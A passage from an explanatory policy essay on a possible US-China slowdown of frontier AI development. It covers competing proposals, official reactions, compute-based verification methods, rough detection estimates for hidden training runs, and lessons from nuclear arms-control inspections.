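Fist, Khan and colleagues propose something narrower in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The government would define in advance when automated research becomes dangerous. If a company passed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, so they mostly recommend preparations that would be useful either way. One is to use the US-China AI dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress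 and prepare ways of checking compliance.

Critics object to the idea for opposite reasons. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want America to Outsource Its Sovereignty* argues that nobody could verify a slowdown in China, so an agreement would slow only the United States. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks AI companies are far too reckless, objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and thereby drawing other companies into the race.

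### Could the United States slow down alone?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the assumption that China would carry on and overtake the US if American developers slowed down. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from them. Chinese developers draw on the outputs of American models, published research, stolen secrets and methods that American companies have already shown to work. The article compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader.

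The effect depends on how the Americans slow down. Suppose Chinese companies gain six months of progress by following American companies closely, and American companies hold back each new model for six months of testing. The Chinese companies would then see each model six months later, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the US lead, though according to ChinaTalk they would probably not eliminate it.

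This is a useful reply to people who say that American restraint requires Chinese agreement, but it rests on a rough estimate of how much China learns by following the United States. Chinese companies might also respond by doing more of their own research. A unilateral slowdown could last only as long as the American lead. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt of decades, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

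### How the two governments replied

Trump responded the day after Amodei's September essay appeared, playing down calls for his administration to slow AI development and saying that the United States was leading China. According to the headline of a *New York Times* report from that week, which Rendall and colleagues cite, Trump thought a smart president was all that was needed to rein in AI. Later that month, the White House and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that does not commit the companies to slow down. According to Amodei, the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators.

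China's reply was also hostile. In the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman blamed "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" for disrupting global AI governance. *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China also has more substantial reasons to suspect Anthropic's motives. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai observes that an earlier set of Amodei's policy proposals overlapped closely with his company's commercial interests.

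However, Beijing was responding to a proposal that China slow down and stay behind. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would put the world in "grave danger" and wanted to keep the best chips out of China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institute, asked what cooperation on safety would even look like if Washington kept restricting China's computing power. Neither government has offered the other a slowdown on equal terms. The subject has drawn some interest in China. The head of its Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. A second Fudan University analysis explains that the conditional pause Anthropic has discussed would need effective verification and both countries' participation.

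### What each method of checking would show

Most ways of checking AI development start from the chips it needs. The judgements in the table are rough, and the entries on secrets are partly inferred from how each method would work.

| Method | What it would detect | What it would miss | Secrets it could expose | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips from the factory onwards | Large shipments or stocks that no one has declared | Smuggled chips, and older chips sold before the count began | Who buys chips, including armed forces | Companies keep sales records, but there is no shared register |
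| Satellite images and power data | Large data centres and new construction | Small or disguised sites, and what the chips are doing | Few that spies cannot already see | Available now |
| Checks built into chips | A chip's location and how many others it works with | Old chips without the feature, and chips that an owner has altered | How heavily a customer uses its chips | Parts exist, but versions secure against governments are probably years away |
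| On-site inspection | The chips present, the training code and the methods used | Undeclared sites | Code, training data and security arrangements | Familiar from arms control, but no agreed procedure for AI |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and forbidden research | Small, loyal or frightened teams | Anything the person knows | Possible now, but unreliable in a police state |

Some of the checks built into chips are quite simple. A chip can estimate its location from how long signals take to reach it from known places, accurately enough (to within tens or hundreds of kilometres) to show which country it is in. A chip could also stop working unless it regularly received a new digital licence. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that checks able to withstand secret tampering by a government would take two to five years to develop, and they had seen no significant progress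 by late 2025. China's suspicions about hidden functions in the H20 show that trust is another difficulty.

On-site inspectors could learn the most about a project, but they would also have the best opportunity to steal its secrets. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests letting an AI system examine the code and report only whether the project complies. This is still speculative, and each country would have to be convinced that the other had not tampered with the system. The outside evaluators at Anthropic have unusually deep access, but China has no reason to rely on people chosen by an American company. Whistleblowing would also be less reliable in China than in the United States, since an American engineer can go to Congress or a newspaper, while a Chinese engineer who did the equivalent could go to prison for revealing state secrets.

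### How a hidden training run might come to light

The size of a secret project largely determines whether anyone would notice it. The estimates in the table are based on a developer running H100s for 100 days at half their maximum speed, or about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per chip. They also assume that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, and costs about $31,000. The last column shows which clusters intelligence agencies could find, based on the judgement of Scher and colleagues.

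| Operations | H100s needed | Power | Cost of chips | Could foreign intelligence find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 120 | 0.2 megawatts | $4 million | Probably not |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 1,200 | 1.6 megawatts | $36 million | Unclear |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 12,000 | 16 megawatts | $360 million | Probably |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 120,000 | 160 megawatts | $3.6 billion | Almost certainly |

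Suppose a government hides the 10<sup>26</sup> run in an aluminium smelter that already uses 500 megawatts. The site's electricity use would rise by only about 3 per cent. But the chips turn nearly all their power into heat, so the building would need cooling equipment that might show up in infrared images. The government would also have to obtain the 12,000 chips, and dozens of well-known engineers might stop publishing or move to a remote town. If each of these four signs (the power, the heat, the missing chips and the missing engineers) had an independent 30 per cent chance of attracting attention, the chance of at least one doing so would be 76 per cent. At 10 per cent each, it would be 34 per cent.

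A cheat could improve those odds by extending the run to 400 days, which would require only about 3,000 chips and four megawatts. Smuggling could supply the chips. The middle estimate for AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 was 140,000, enough for about 12 of the 100-day runs if all of them were H100s. Even if a foreign agency noticed the smelter, it would still have to find out, before the run ended, what the chips were doing.

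The draft treaty sets its limit at 10<sup>24</sup>, where outside detection is weakest. Verification would have to rely mostly on inspectors, chip records and whistleblowers, and a single missing shipment of chips could be enough to break the limit. Governments could verify a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> or 10<sup>27</sup> much more easily, but it would allow far more powerful models, and better training methods would make it more permissive every year. MAIM has an advantage if superintelligence needs an enormous data centre, because it only requires finding the largest projects.

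### What nuclear inspectors could count

Nuclear negotiators faced the same choice between a strict limit and one they could check. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where explosions were harder to detect. The first treaties on long-range missiles and missile defences, in 1972, relied on satellites to check compliance and on a promise not to interfere with them. Inspections began only with the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. Under the 1991 START treaty, the two sides exchanged the coordinates of their missile sites and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years.

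Those inspectors had an easier task in some ways. A missile is useful only as a weapon or a space rocket, and once a government has cut it up, the other side can be sure it is gone. A chip can switch within hours from serving customers to training a forbidden model. Anyone can also copy a finished model onto hard drives, so an inspector who arrives a week late may find nothing to destroy.

Uranium enrichment plants are a closer comparison, because they can make fuel for reactors or material for bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, and it can measure how much uranium goes in and comes out. But in the 1980s its inspectors visited the sites that Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme, which was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Many governments later accepted wider inspections. Inspectors under an AI agreement would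 need similar powers to visit undeclared sites, which is the kind of inspection governments like least.

China has never let foreign inspectors count its nuclear weapons, but it does admit international inspectors to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It might accept inspections of data centres more readily if a treaty treated the centres as industrial sites. The United States could be the more reluctant party, as it was over biological weapons, because its AI companies have at least as many secrets to protect as its drug companies do.

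The United States and China could test verification methods before agreeing on any limit. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to see how well their instruments worked. Two years later, both governments ratified a 1974 treaty that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. An AI version could use a few hundred old chips and a model that anyone can download. Engineers from one country would try to hide a training run among ordinary work, and engineers from the other would try to find it.
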